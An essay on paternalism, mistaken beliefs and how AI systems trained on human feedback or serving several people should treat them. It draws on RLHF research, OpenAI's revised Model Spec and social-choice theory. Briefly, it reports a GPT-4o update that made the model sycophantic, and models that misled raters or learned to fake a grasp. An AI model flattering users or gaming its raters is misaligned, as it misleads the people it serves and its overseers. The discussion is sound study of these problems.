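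Hanson suggests something similar for governments in *Paternalism Is About Bias*. Instead of banning risky products, a government could let special shops sell them to customers who pass a test showing that they understand the regulators' disapproval. He thinks governments don't allow such shops because people would use them, and that regulators and citizens each consider the other side biased while underestimating their own bias. A walker could pass such a test without agreeing with the helper, by saying "you think there's a cliff, and I think you're wrong." If the edge is visible, the helper could reasonably ask the walker to look at it before letting them go. If the helper has only an opinion to offer, the helper should usually let the walker go after that answer.

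### The knowledge objection

A government that protects millions of people from their own mistakes is a very different case from one helper on a path. Some economists and lawyers favour what Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, call new paternalism. Older paternalists told people not to drink because they thought drinking was bad, whereas new paternalists accept each person's own preferences and try to help people satisfy them, for example by taxing fatty foods or enrolling employees in savings plans unless they opt out. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, two leading advocates, count a choice as inferior if the person would change it given "complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities, and no lack of willpower". This standard is close to the idea of an informed preference.

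Rizzo and Whitman set aside whether that is the right standard and ask whether policymakers could know enough to apply it. They model their objection on the economist Friedrich Hayek's criticism of central planning, which was that planners lack the knowledge that is scattered among millions of people. A paternalist policymaker would need to know:

1. what people's "true" preferences are;
2. how strong each of their biases is;
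3. what people already do to control their own biases;
4. how biases affect each other;
5. whether a policy would make people stop controlling themselves;
6. how much people differ in all these respects.

Rizzo and Whitman accept that a policymaker who knew all this could help people by their own standards. But they argue that no policymaker does, and that without this knowledge, policymakers will tend to substitute their own preferences. According to an Econlib review, their later book, *Escaping Paternalism*, makes a series of "even if" arguments. One is that even if we accept economists' idea of rationality, researchers don't know how well laboratory results apply to ordinary life.

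Saving shows how hard it can be to identify a true preference. Someone might prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. They are patient about the distant future and impatient about the present, so they keep planning to save and then spending the money. New paternalists usually treat the patient preference as the real one. Whitman and Rizzo reply in *Paternalist Slopes* that the theory gives no reason to do so, since making the person consistently impatient would remove the inconsistency just as well. There is also no single patient preference to favour, because people's impatience changes gradually with the length of the delay. And some people save too much and later regret having enjoyed themselves so little.

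The objection is much weaker in the cliff case. The helper knows the relevant preference, because almost nobody walking home wants to fall off a cliff. The helper doesn't need to know how strong the walker's bias is, since the walker should stop whether they put the chance of a cliff at 0.0001 or at 0.01. The helper is also dealing with only one person, who can reply. Both of them can find out who was right within a minute. But someone who saves more because of a government scheme may wait forty years to learn whether they are glad, and will never see how their life would have gone otherwise.

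Diet lies between the two. A tax on sugary drinks may benefit someone who wants to stop drinking them but can't. Someone who simply likes them pays the same tax and gets nothing. A label stating the sugar content would inform both people and cost neither very much, but it may do little for someone who already knows the content and drinks them anyway.

Much of the objection applies again if the helper builds fences instead of grabbing people. A fence stops the parent and the parachutist as well as the careless walker. It may also lead people to stop watching where they step, on other paths as well as this one. Biases can also offset each other. A walker who underestimates how many paths end at cliffs might be safe because they also have an exaggerated fear of heights, and a helper who cured the fear would put them in danger.

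Whitman and Rizzo also worry that mild paternalism leads to stronger kinds. They argue that the people who adopt a sensible policy now may not be the people who later decide how far to extend it, and that vague ideas such as "too impatient" provide no obvious place to stop. They don't claim that one policy logically implies the next. Thaler mocked this fear in Cato Unbound (2010), comparing it to a phobia of being gently pushed down a slope while standing on completely flat ground. He added that it sometimes accompanies a fear of being given helpful directions when lost.

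The joke is fair to Thaler's mildest proposals, since someone who asks for directions can ignore them. It is less fair to the general worry. A rule that allows stopping people who are about to walk off a cliff has a fairly clear limit, but extending it to anything they will regret could cover many everyday choices.

Even if policymakers make mistakes, they might make fewer than the people they protect. Glaeser (2006), in *Paternalism and Psychology*, argues against this because consumers have stronger incentives to correct their own errors than government decision-makers do. *Expert Paternalism* argues the opposite, that experts decide better than laypeople even when both have similar biases. The original cliff case shows a weakness in the argument from incentives. Nobody has a stronger incentive to avoid the cliff than the walker, but it has no effect because the walker thinks there is no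 cliff. Incentives should work better for someone who buys the same food every week and notices how they feel afterwards.

### Thanks in hindsight

Once the walker sees the edge, they will probably thank the helper. Parents often justify strictness similarly, by saying that their children will be grateful one day. One possible general rule is that interference is justified if the person later approves of it.

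Arneson explains that Feinberg rejects the rule because whether a choice is voluntary depends on how the person makes it, and later approval can't change that. Suppose some young adults take up smoking because it suits their image of themselves. They know that older people tend to regret having started, because they care more about health and less about style than young people do. If the young adults' choice is voluntary enough, a soft paternalist can't forbid it for the sake of their future selves. Similarly, a debt doesn't become void because the borrower later thinks it was foolish to borrow.

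This example is stronger in principle than in practice, because many young smokers make the ordinary factual mistake of underestimating how hard it will be to stop, and others start before they are adults. But if someone really did know the facts and cared more about style, their choice would not be a mistake, even though their older self dislikes it.

Interference can also produce the gratitude that is supposed to justify it. Suppose a helper stops the musician on the way to a brass band rehearsal and makes them study Greek for ten years, until they love Homer, find brass bands tedious, and warmly thank the helper. Another helper forces a contented student of Greek to play the trombone instead, and after ten years is thanked just as warmly. If opposite interferences would both have earned gratitude, we can't use that gratitude to judge which was right.

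The walker's thanks don't have this fault, because the helper has only shown them a fact relevant to a wish they already had. Their thanks are good evidence that the helper judged the wish correctly. But the helper acted because of the wish, so holding the walker back would have been just as justified if the walker had been too proud to thank anyone.

Even as evidence, thanks can be misleading. If a helper turns someone back from a safe path and tells them there was a cliff, that person may be grateful for the rest of their life. Only survivors can thank or blame a helper. A helper who stops too many people will hear complaints from those who were in no danger, while one who stops too few may never hear from anyone. A helper who relied only on what people said afterwards might therefore learn to stop too few people.

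The helper has to act before the person can thank them, so they can only predict whether the person will. This is easy to predict at a cliff and much harder elsewhere. On Minds Almost Meeting, a podcast that Hanson hosts with the philosopher Agnes Callard, Callard described her eight-year-old son's offer never to play another video game if he could have a dog. She told him that he would want to play again, and doubted that a dog would satisfy him in the same way. But she said that she sometimes isn't sure she is right.

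One person discussing Hanson's parable wrote that they had once had irrational intentions and had been grateful to someone who talked sense into them, so they would grab the man at the cliff and try to change his mind. Their gratitude is a better guide than the musician's because they were grateful for a conversation in which they could have disagreed. It supports holding someone long enough to talk, but not until they agree.

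## AI systems trained and instructed by people who may be mistaken

Developers train many AI systems to help by asking people to judge examples of the systems' behaviour. If those people are mistaken in the way the walker is, they can teach a system to do things they would hate, and the mistake then affects everyone the system later helps.

### How a false belief gets into training

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People known as raters look at two examples of a system's behaviour and choose the better one. A program finds scores that would explain their choices, and further training pushes the system towards behaviour with high scores. In the standard model, a rater chooses example A over example B with probability

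exp(*αR*A) / (exp(*αR*A) + exp(*αR*B)),

where *R*A and *R*B are what the examples are worth to the rater, and a larger *α* means that the rater picks the better one more reliably.

Suppose a crowd of raters must say whether a robot guide should keep leading people along the footpath or stop. They have all misread the notice as the walker did, so they value going on at about +0.9 and stopping at 0. If *α* is 1, about 71 per cent of them will choose going on. From that percentage, the program estimates that going on is worth 0.9 more than stopping, when a correct reading of the notice would make it worth 199.2 less. Hiring ten times as many raters who make the same mistake will only make the estimate of 0.9 more precise.

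Raters can also be wrong about what the system has done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching on video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong movement. The paper also cites later work in which language models misled people who had too little time or expertise to check the models' answers and programs properly.

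### The road along the cliff

A rater can be right about everything on the screen but wrong about what the system will do after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) illustrates this with a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater sees the car complete both journeys safely and prefers the short one, expecting the trained car to drive just as well. But the trained car may copy the journey imperfectly and go over the edge, or it may copy that stretch perfectly and go over the edge further along.

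The rater wants the same things as any passenger and is wrong only about how safe the driver is. Suppose that arriving by the cliff road is worth +1, arriving by the inland road is worth +0.5, and a crash is worth −1000. If the car goes over the cliff once in 10,000 trips, the cliff road is worth about +0.9 and is the better choice. If the car goes over once in 100 trips, the cliff road is worth about −9. The inland road becomes better once the car goes over more than about once in 2,000 trips, and nobody could tell from one clip of good driving whether the crash rate is that high.

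Earlier models of raters leave this belief out. In one, raters add up what happened in each clip, which favours the short road because the car arrived sooner and didn't crash. In another, they judge each action by how well things could go if the car drove perfectly afterwards, which also favours the short road. Dandekar and colleagues propose that raters judge an action by how they expect the car to drive afterwards. Their formula has the same form as the standard one, but replaces each clip's worth with the sum of its actions' *advantages*. An action's advantage is how much better it is to take that action and then let the car drive as the rater expects than to let it drive that way from the start.

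According to the paper, raters *ought* to believe whatever would lead them to give the feedback that produces the best trained agent. If they could make unlimited comparisons without error, and the agent could learn any behaviour, they should judge as though it would drive perfectly. If the agent has too little data or a poor turning circle, they should judge by the best it can achieve. Because this ideal depends on the results of training, the most useful belief isn't necessarily true.

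A theorem limits the damage from a wrong belief. Let *δ* be the gap between the rater's estimate of an action's value in some situation and the ideal estimate. Let *γ* be the discount factor, a number below 1 by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. Then

return after training ≥ best achievable return − *δ* / (1 − *γ*).

With *γ* at 0.9, an estimate that is wrong by 2 can reduce total discounted reward by at most 20. Dividing by 1 − *γ* allows for the worst case, in which the agent faces the same situation and makes the same mistake at every step. An error too small to change which action looks best does not reduce the reward.

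The proof assumes one-step examples, raters who always choose what they think is better, and an agent that learns a separate response to each situation and obeys every preference. The paper extends the result to several errors and concludes that only the largest one matters. This seems to also require that each situation contain at most one error. A rater who overrates the cliff road by 1 and underrates the inland road by 1 may choose the cliff road even though it is nearly 2 worse. If *γ* is 0, meaning that nothing after that choice counts, the formula allows a loss of only 1.

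Dandekar and colleagues also tested the idea with less idealized learning, using a simulated seven-by-seven grid. The agent starts in one corner and receives a reward of 200 for reaching the next corner along the same edge. Two squares on that edge are cliffs. Entering either one gives a reward of -200 and ends the journey, and every other step gives -1. The shortest safe route takes eight moves and passes beside both cliffs. Some agents always moved as they intended, while others made a fixed share of their moves at random. Simulated raters assumed a value for that share, and the agents learned from the raters' preferences over 100 random journeys. The table shows the average return after training.

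| Random moves the raters assumed | Agent makes none | Agent makes 10% | Agent makes 30% | Agent makes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Raters with the right belief produced the best agent in three of the four columns. When raters underestimated the randomness of the clumsier agents, those agents learned to walk close to the cliffs and often fell off. But agents that moved at random 10 per cent of the time did better with raters who wrongly assumed that they never did. With the clumsiest agents, raters who assumed 10 per cent did worse than raters who assumed none, even though their belief was closer to the truth. So the experiment shows that overconfident raters can cause falls, but making raters slightly less wrong may not improve the agent.

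### Changing what raters believe about a car

Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether real people's preferences depend on such beliefs. They randomly divided online participants into three groups. One group watched a simulated car obey the law, avoid obstacles and overtake a slower vehicle. Another watched the car drift across lanes and crash. The third saw no video. Everyone compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, one car saved time in a way that could be dangerous if it drove imperfectly, and the other was more cautious. For example, one overtook a slow car on a single-lane road while the other stayed behind it.

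Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers randomly dropped eight of these to leave three groups of 46. Participants who had watched the bad driving chose the cautious car more often than those who had watched the good driving (*p* = 0.015 after correction for multiple comparisons). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we drew one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had watched the bad driving would be more cautious about two times out of three, ignoring ties. The group that saw no video didn't differ significantly from either of the others.

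This is decent evidence that beliefs about a driver affect which driving people prefer, because the groups compared the same kinds of clips and differed only in what they had watched beforehand. It is weaker evidence about how much those beliefs matter in ordinary training. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, and the attention checks removed more than two-fifths of the participants. The instructions also presented the task as teaching a car, not rating clips, to make people think about what the car might do later, and raters with blander instructions might think about that less. Nobody trained a car on these answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the more cautious group would have produced a safer one.

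The researchers suggest telling raters about an agent's known limitations, or collecting feedback in rounds and showing raters how the agent currently drives before each round. They admit that raters may not know how to interpret technical information. Showing them the driving is more like leading the walker to the cliff's edge and pointing, but it works only if the clips include the situations where the agent fails.

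### Reading feedback through the rater's beliefs

If nobody can correct a rater's mistaken belief in time, knowing that belief may be enough. A rater who praises a robot hand for grasping a ball, when the hand is only in front of it, has still told us that grasping is good. Lang and Forré propose crediting the behaviour the rater believed they saw instead of the behaviour that took place.

They describe behaviour by its features, the things a rater cares about, such as whether the hand holds the ball. The true value of a behaviour is the sum, over all features, of how far each is actually present multiplied by how much the rater likes it. The rating is the same sum, but uses how far the rater *believes* each feature is present. If we know the beliefs and the ratings, we can try to work out how much the rater likes each feature, and then use that to calculate the value of what really happened.

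The footpath shows how this works. Let *h* be what getting home is worth and *f* what a fall is worth, and treat the rater's probabilities as the strengths of these two features. A rater who puts the chance of a cliff at 0.0001 rates a walk at 0.8999, so

0.9999*h* + 0.0001*f* = 0.8999.

This equation has many solutions. It fits a rater for whom getting home is worth 1 and a fall −1000, but it also fits one for whom getting home is worth 0.9 and a fall only −0.1. Suppose the same rater sees another walk, puts the chance of a cliff at 0.2 and rates it at −199.2. Then

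0.8*h* + 0.2*f* = −199.2,

and the only solution to both equations is *h* = 1 and *f* = −1000. If the walk that the rater scored at 0.8999 in fact ended in a fall, the system can now correct its score to −1000.

The method therefore recovers what raters want if their beliefs vary in the right ways. Every combination of features that can really occur must be a weighted sum, possibly with negative weights, of combinations that the rater believes in at some point. This condition is enough to make the model of the rater what Lang and Forré call *complete*, meaning that no ambiguity about the value of behaviour remains. A rater who always puts the chance of a cliff at 0.0001 would not meet this condition, because their ratings would never show how much they dread falling. One remedy that fits the theory is to show them simulated scenes, including one in which someone plainly falls. It also helps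 to know something about the rater's values in advance. For example, if a fall to the left must be as bad as a fall to the right, ratings of either one are enough to learn the value of both.

This calculation, though, depends on knowing exactly what the rater believes. Suppose we know that getting home is worth 1, but we think the rater put the chance of a cliff at 0.001 when they actually put it at 0.0001. The same rating of 0.8999 would then imply that a fall is worth about −99, a tenth of the right figure. The theory also assumes that total value is the sum of the values of individual features. Its main form assumes that raters can give exact scores, although Lang and Forré cover choices between pairs for a special case in an appendix.

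Lang and Forré accept that nobody knows which features people use, let alone exactly what they believe about each one. They therefore show that a broader model can replace the true one if it is complete and can represent every set of values and ratings that the true model allows. The broader model could use different features from the rater's, provided that a linear translation converts its features into the rater's and fits the rater's beliefs about what they see. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal workings of large AI models, since researchers have had some success in translating these into concepts people recognise. They present this idea as preliminary, and their paper is theoretical.

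Nobody can tell a person's beliefs from their wants by their choices alone, so this proposal takes the beliefs from another source. Even if it worked perfectly, an AI would learn only the rater's values, so Demski's objection to value learning would still apply.

### A limit on making people more mistaken

The proposals so far concern people whose mistakes already exist when they give feedback. A system that talks to people every day can also create mistakes or make them worse. The rule in *Constructive Alignment* against worsening such mistakes, which the paper calls epistemic integrity, has a formal version. For each belief *b* that influences what a person wants, with *E*(*b*) for its factual error,

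expected *E*(*b* at the next step) ≤ *E*(*b* now).

The constraint covers only factual errors, so a system must not treat a moral disagreement as a mistake to correct. The paper also calls for caution where reliable evidence is limited, because judgements about who is mistaken can be wrong. For example, a helper who mistook the safe path for the dangerous one would think that walkers they scared away from it had become better informed.

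The constraint rules out flattering the careless walker's reasoning or falsely claiming that there is a bull on the path. But it doesn't require the helper to warn the walker, because saying nothing leaves the walker's error unchanged, which the formula allows. The reason to warn has to come from the rest of the proposal, in which the system tries to improve people's well-being and the constraint only limits how it does so. The paper adds that a system *may* reduce errors where there is reliable evidence.

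The formula is too strict in one respect, because it applies to each belief separately and so doesn't let a system introduce a small error to remove a large one. Suppose a warning saves the walker but leaves them convinced that one footpath in a hundred ends at a cliff, when the true figure is one in ten thousand. The warning has improved their belief about this path but made them less accurate about others. If the helper could expect this, the formula read literally would forbid the warning. Weighting errors by the harm they are likely to do would avoid this result, but someone would have to choose the weights.

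The constraint might also conflict with another in the same paper, which limits how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences. Learning of the cliff reverses the walker's preference for the path in a second. The paper measures such shifts against what would have happened under some baseline, such as a human tutor in education. An AI that shouts a warning has shifted nothing if the baseline is a passer-by who would have shouted anyway, but it has had a large and sudden influence if the baseline is an empty footpath.

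### Written instructions about mistaken users

Developers also write down how they want their models to treat people. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* aimed to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models must understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that faithfulness doesn't mean literal obedience. For example, a model comparing job offers may assume that the user still wants the predictable hours they once mentioned, but it must state the assumption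 and let the user correct it.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage closest to the cliff case, which comes from the new text of the spec. OpenAI thinks that a model which follows instructions only literally fails people in cases they didn't anticipate, but that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines their agency and risks paternalism. The model should therefore consider how the user might respond to relevant information, to consequences they have overlooked, or to a chance to think more carefully. It can raise these points and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

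In Yudkowsky's terms, OpenAI wants its models to use a person's volition when choosing what to tell them, and the person's decision when choosing what to do. Mowshowitz summarises this as warning people that they are being foolish and then letting them go ahead. For example, someone about to send an angry email might regret it later, so the model can point this out. If they still want to send it, the model should give that wish more weight than its own forecast of regret.

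Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and who later asks for a chocolate fondant. The model asks once whether they want to make an exception, and orders the fondant if they say yes. If the order is for cupcakes for their child's class, the model doesn't ask. This is like a helper briefly holding back a walker who agreed to it in advance, and letting go as soon as the walker says so.

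The instructions are stricter when a model acts on someone's behalf. In another of Clubic's examples, a model booking a business trip to London may not exceed the agreed budget of $4,000 or the limit of 24 hours, even if doing so would serve the user's interests. If it found a far better flight for $4,050, it could ask about it but not buy it. The helper who brings lemonade instead of orange juice has more freedom, since they act on a guess about what their friend would want. The user sometimes misses a good flight because of the London rule, but the rule also prevents a model from spending their money on a wrong guess.

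OpenAI gave a general reason for this kind of restraint in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If OpenAI trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. This is nearly the opposite of CEV, which would make humanity's extrapolated wishes the AI's own aim. But the argument applies better to values than to facts, because a company doesn't settle any moral question when its model tells someone that a path ends at a cliff.

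Mowshowitz complains that several principles would support the same answer in many of the new examples, so readers learn little from them about hard cases. The email and the fondant do have this weakness, since the stakes are low, there is time to ask, and the user understands the question. A harder case is a user who orders a model to delete a folder, believing it is a spare copy, when it holds the only copy of ten years' work. The model can pause and tell the user this, which causes almost no inconvenience, and software can usually wait when a helper beside a cliff cannot. But if the user answers that the model is wrong and repeats the order, the quoted passage favours deleting the folder. The value of harm minimisation might count against this. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it includes taking account of an action's foreseeable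 consequences as well as respecting firm safety limits.

OpenAI's document is closer to following instructions than to serving informed preferences, because the model normally follows the user's choice once the user has confirmed it. Informed preferences still determine when the model should speak up. Likewise, if a model expects that OpenAI would regret an instruction it gave, the model should raise the matter rather than act on the prediction.

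Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a written constitution for a similar purpose. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI's document consists of principles and rules of action, while Claude's constitution emphasises character and virtue. The difference could matter for mistaken users, because a rule can settle in advance that the model follows a confirmed request, whereas relying on good character leaves more to judgement in each case. But an emphasis on character doesn't by itself mean that Claude should be more willing than OpenAI's models to override people's current beliefs in favour of their informed preferences. A person of good character would warn the walker, but good people disagree about whether to hold back someone who has heard the warning and doesn't believe it.

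Training may also fail to make a model follow its developer's written instructions. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports the company's statement that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new document. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of models against their developers' published rules, describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o more sycophantic, meaning readier to flatter and agree with people, although the company's specification said it shouldn't be. OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted different feedback signals. A walker who is sure the path is safe may well prefer a model that agrees with them to one that keeps mentioning a cliff, so feedback collected before they reach the edge can train a model to break the rule meant to protect them.

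## Several people with different beliefs about the danger

An AI that followed CEV would serve many people at once, and they might disagree about where the danger is. Suppose a guide is leading two walkers who have to stay together, and the path forks in fog. One branch leads home and the other ends at a cliff. The first walker wants to get home and is sure the cliff is on the right. The second is a parachutist who wants to jump and is sure the cliff is on the left, so both ask the guide to go left.

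Only one of them can be right about where the left branch leads. If it leads home, the parachutist has carried the equipment for nothing, and if it ends at the cliff, the first walker may die. So a guide who does what they both ask is certain to take one of them to the wrong place.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Economists usually accept the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that the principle is too broad because it ignores people's reasons. He calls it *spurious unanimity* when people prefer the same thing for conflicting reasons.

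In Mongin's example, a poor country must decide whether to have a bridge built to a rich neighbour, at no cost to itself. One group expects the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods and people that the country's old way of life will disappear, and hopes that it will. The other group loves the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience, so everyone wants the bridge. Mongin thinks this agreement gives an outside organisation no reason to pay for it, because the organisation could only take its reasons from the people, whose reasons conflict. He concludes only that the agreement doesn't settle whether the bridge should be built, not that building it would be a mistake.

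The fork has the same structure. Let *q* be the chance, in a walker's opinion, that the left branch leads home, and let *H* and *C* be what home and the cliff are worth to that walker. Then

value of going left − value of going right = (2*q* − 1) × (*H* − *C*).

The first walker and the parachutist disagree about the facts and about what they want, but the two disagreements cancel out. Both brackets are positive for the first walker and negative for the parachutist, so multiplying them gives a positive answer for both.

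### The duel and a narrower rule

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give the example of two men who agree to fight a duel, though either can back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. A man with these values prefers to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6 (about 83 per cent). Each man thinks his chance is at least 85 per cent, so he values the duel at no less than 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1.

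Their chances of winning can't add up to 170 per cent. If the two men agreed on the odds, at least one of them would refuse to fight. Whoever wins, one man gains 1 and the other loses 5, so the duel also leaves them worse off in total. Gilboa and his co-authors say that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, but they don't say that someone must stop it.

They therefore restrict the Pareto principle to choices in which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too. They prove that, when each person and society as a whole maximise expected utility, society meets this condition exactly when

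society's probability of an event = *v*₁*P*₁ + *v*₂*P*₂ + …, and

society's utility for an outcome = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + …,

where *P*₁ and *U*₁ are the first person's probability and utility, and so on, and the *v*'s add up to 1. (Adding a constant to the utilities makes no difference.) The economist John Harsanyi had already derived the weighted sum of utilities for people who share the same probabilities. The surprising part is that a rule about cases where people agree on the probabilities also determines how to combine their beliefs when they don't.

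The weights on beliefs and on utilities are separate, so a group can trust one member more about paths without giving that member's wishes more influence. If the guide gives the two walkers' opinions equal weight, and they are equally sure, the combined chance that the left branch leads home is one half. The guide then has no reason to prefer left to right, even though both walkers prefer left. Without further conditions, the theorem allows some weights to be zero or even negative, so it doesn't guarantee that everyone counts.

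The unrestricted principle, that society should respect every unanimous preference, causes worse problems. Mongin had shown earlier that if people differ in both beliefs and tastes, and society must maximise expected utility, this principle leads to a form of dictatorship or to contradiction. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds that respecting unanimity without ignoring somebody remains difficult even if society may treat people's beliefs more flexibly.

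*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a later rule, which counts a unanimous preference only if there is some belief that would give each person reason to hold that preference if they all shared it. They don't have to agree on the probabilities already. Two walkers who both want to get home, and who put the chance of a cliff at 0.0001 and 0.0005, pass this test because both would still walk on at either figure. The duellists and the walkers at the fork fail it. The paper treats beliefs and tastes differently on the grounds that tastes can't be wrong, whereas people with incompatible beliefs can't all be right.

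### Why averaging can lose evidence

Averaging people's opinions is a poor way to combine what they know. Suppose two walkers have both read the notice, but only the first feels the wind from ahead and only the second hears the waves. The first puts the chance of a cliff at about 0.43 and the second at about 0.33, so both think the path is probably safe. The average is 0.38, but a walker who had read the notice and noticed both clues would put the chance at 0.6.

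Mongin gives a starker case. Two people each draw a ball from an urn with few white balls, put it back and tell nobody its colour. An observer asks each whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who has drawn a white ball thinks the other probably drew a black one, and answers "odd". If both say "odd", the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is two, which is even. If one ball in ten is white, each person puts the chance of an even total at 0.1. The average is also 0.1, but the correct figure is 1.

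*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises this problem for the restricted Pareto rule, which can make society follow an agreement that everyone would abandon after pooling their information. The paper adds that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the rule would already know enough to pool that information. A helper should therefore combine the evidence first, and consider averaging people's beliefs only where they still disagree. CEV would do something like this, since it is based on what people would want if they all knew what the AI knows.

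### A machine that settles bets

The mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch reached a very different result by asking what people would agree to before anyone pooled the evidence. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties, such as a couple or two countries, who might build a machine to act for both. Critch and Russell (2017) call these parties the machine's *principals* in *Servant of Many Masters*. Each principal judges a proposed policy by their own beliefs and values, as in policy alignment for one person. A policy is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other policy would look better to one principal without looking worse to another.

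In one example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, and neither cares what colour it is. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. They could tell the robot to cut the cake in half, or to give it all to whoever is right about the colour.

| Policy | What Alice expects | What Bob expects | Actual total, whatever the colour |
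|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the cake in half | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Give it all to whoever is right | 27 | 27 | 30 |

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet, so cutting the cake in half isn't efficient. Critch and Russell prove that a robot that keeps fixed weights on their utilities can't give each of them an expected utility of 27.

If the robot can choose between plans at random, every efficient plan maximises a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, for some pair of weights. Alice's expected utility counts the outcome with a red cake at 0.9 and the outcome with a green one at 0.1, and Bob's does the reverse. So once the robot sees the cake, it should choose as if it had multiplied each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to the colour it saw.

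If the starting weights are equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 9 × 30 = 270, while halving it scores 9 × 20 + 20 = 200, so she gets all of it. A second disagreement this strong would raise the ratio to 81 to 1 if Alice was right again, or return it to 1 to 1 if Bob was right. If they had given the same probability to everything the robot saw, the ratio would never have changed, and the rule would be the same as Harsanyi's.

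Anyone who learns that Alice predicts well should trust her predictions more, but the robot also does more of what she wants. Critch's result therefore conflicts with the rule from the duel, under which trust in someone's beliefs needn't affect how much their wishes count. If the only choices are to hold the duel or call it off, a machine that is efficient by the duellists' own beliefs has to let them fight.

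### Whether the loser was treated fairly

Bob agreed to the bet knowing what Alice believed, and he expected to gain from it. Critch and Russell's theorem assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own, so nobody has tricked him. Another argument for efficiency is that each party may walk away from a shared machine if they could do better without it. Two countries that can't agree might each build a powerful AI and race to finish first, leaving less time to make either one safe.

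But Critch doesn't think that machines ought to follow his rule. In an interview with Filan (2020), he called the result unfair to people who had been mistaken about what they were agreeing to. He said there was a trade-off between fairness and cooperation, and he didn't know the right balance. The misuse he could most easily imagine was someone simply running the formula, with people signing up eagerly because of false beliefs and then suffering for it.

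The cliff example shows how badly people with inaccurate beliefs could suffer. Suppose the careless walker, who puts the chance of a cliff at 0.0001, shares a robot with a careful companion, who puts it at 0.2. They start with equal weights, and the path does end at a cliff. Because the companion thought the cliff 2,000 times as likely, the companion's weight is now 2,000 times the careless walker's. The robot can either pull the careless walker back from the edge, which is worth 1,000 to that walker, or run an errand for the companion, who is in no danger. If the companion doesn't care whether the careless walker survives, the robot will run the errand as long as it is worth more than half as much as getting home.

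The careless walker expected to lose very little by accepting these terms, since a 0.0001 chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 0.1. On a safe path, the weights would even have moved slightly in their favour, to about 5 to 4. But their consent rests on the same mistake that led them towards the edge. If their ignorance of the cliff is a reason for a helper to disregard their decision to keep going, it is also a reason to disregard their agreement to go unprotected if there is a cliff. A helper who knew about the cliff and accepted that agreement would be exploiting them. The agreement is easier to defend if nobody knew where the path led and both walkers had heard each other's reasons.

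Markets can produce a similar result. Blume and Easley (2006) show in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that in any Pareto-optimal division of goods over time, whether a consumer survives in the market depends only on their beliefs and patience. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) propose a way to judge financial systems when traders hold different beliefs, and examine restrictions such as borrowing limits. A shared robot could have a similar limit. If nobody's share of the weight could fall below a tenth, the companion's errand would have to be worth more than 111 times as much as getting home before the robot put it ahead of the careless walker's life, but both walkers would expect to gain a little less from the robot at the start.

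Critch would rather correct the mistaken belief. He told Filan that we should try not to disturb people's preferences, but that people can change each other's beliefs by sharing information. His paper leaves this step out, but he would like institutions that jointly control powerful AI systems to share what they know.

Talking won't always produce agreement. Robert Aumann proved that two people who start with the same prior can't knowingly go on disagreeing about the probability of an event, but Critch thinks real people don't start with the same prior, because their genes and cultures differ. He also suspects that people who think they disagree often mean different things by the same words.

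### Conflicts that remain when everyone knows the facts

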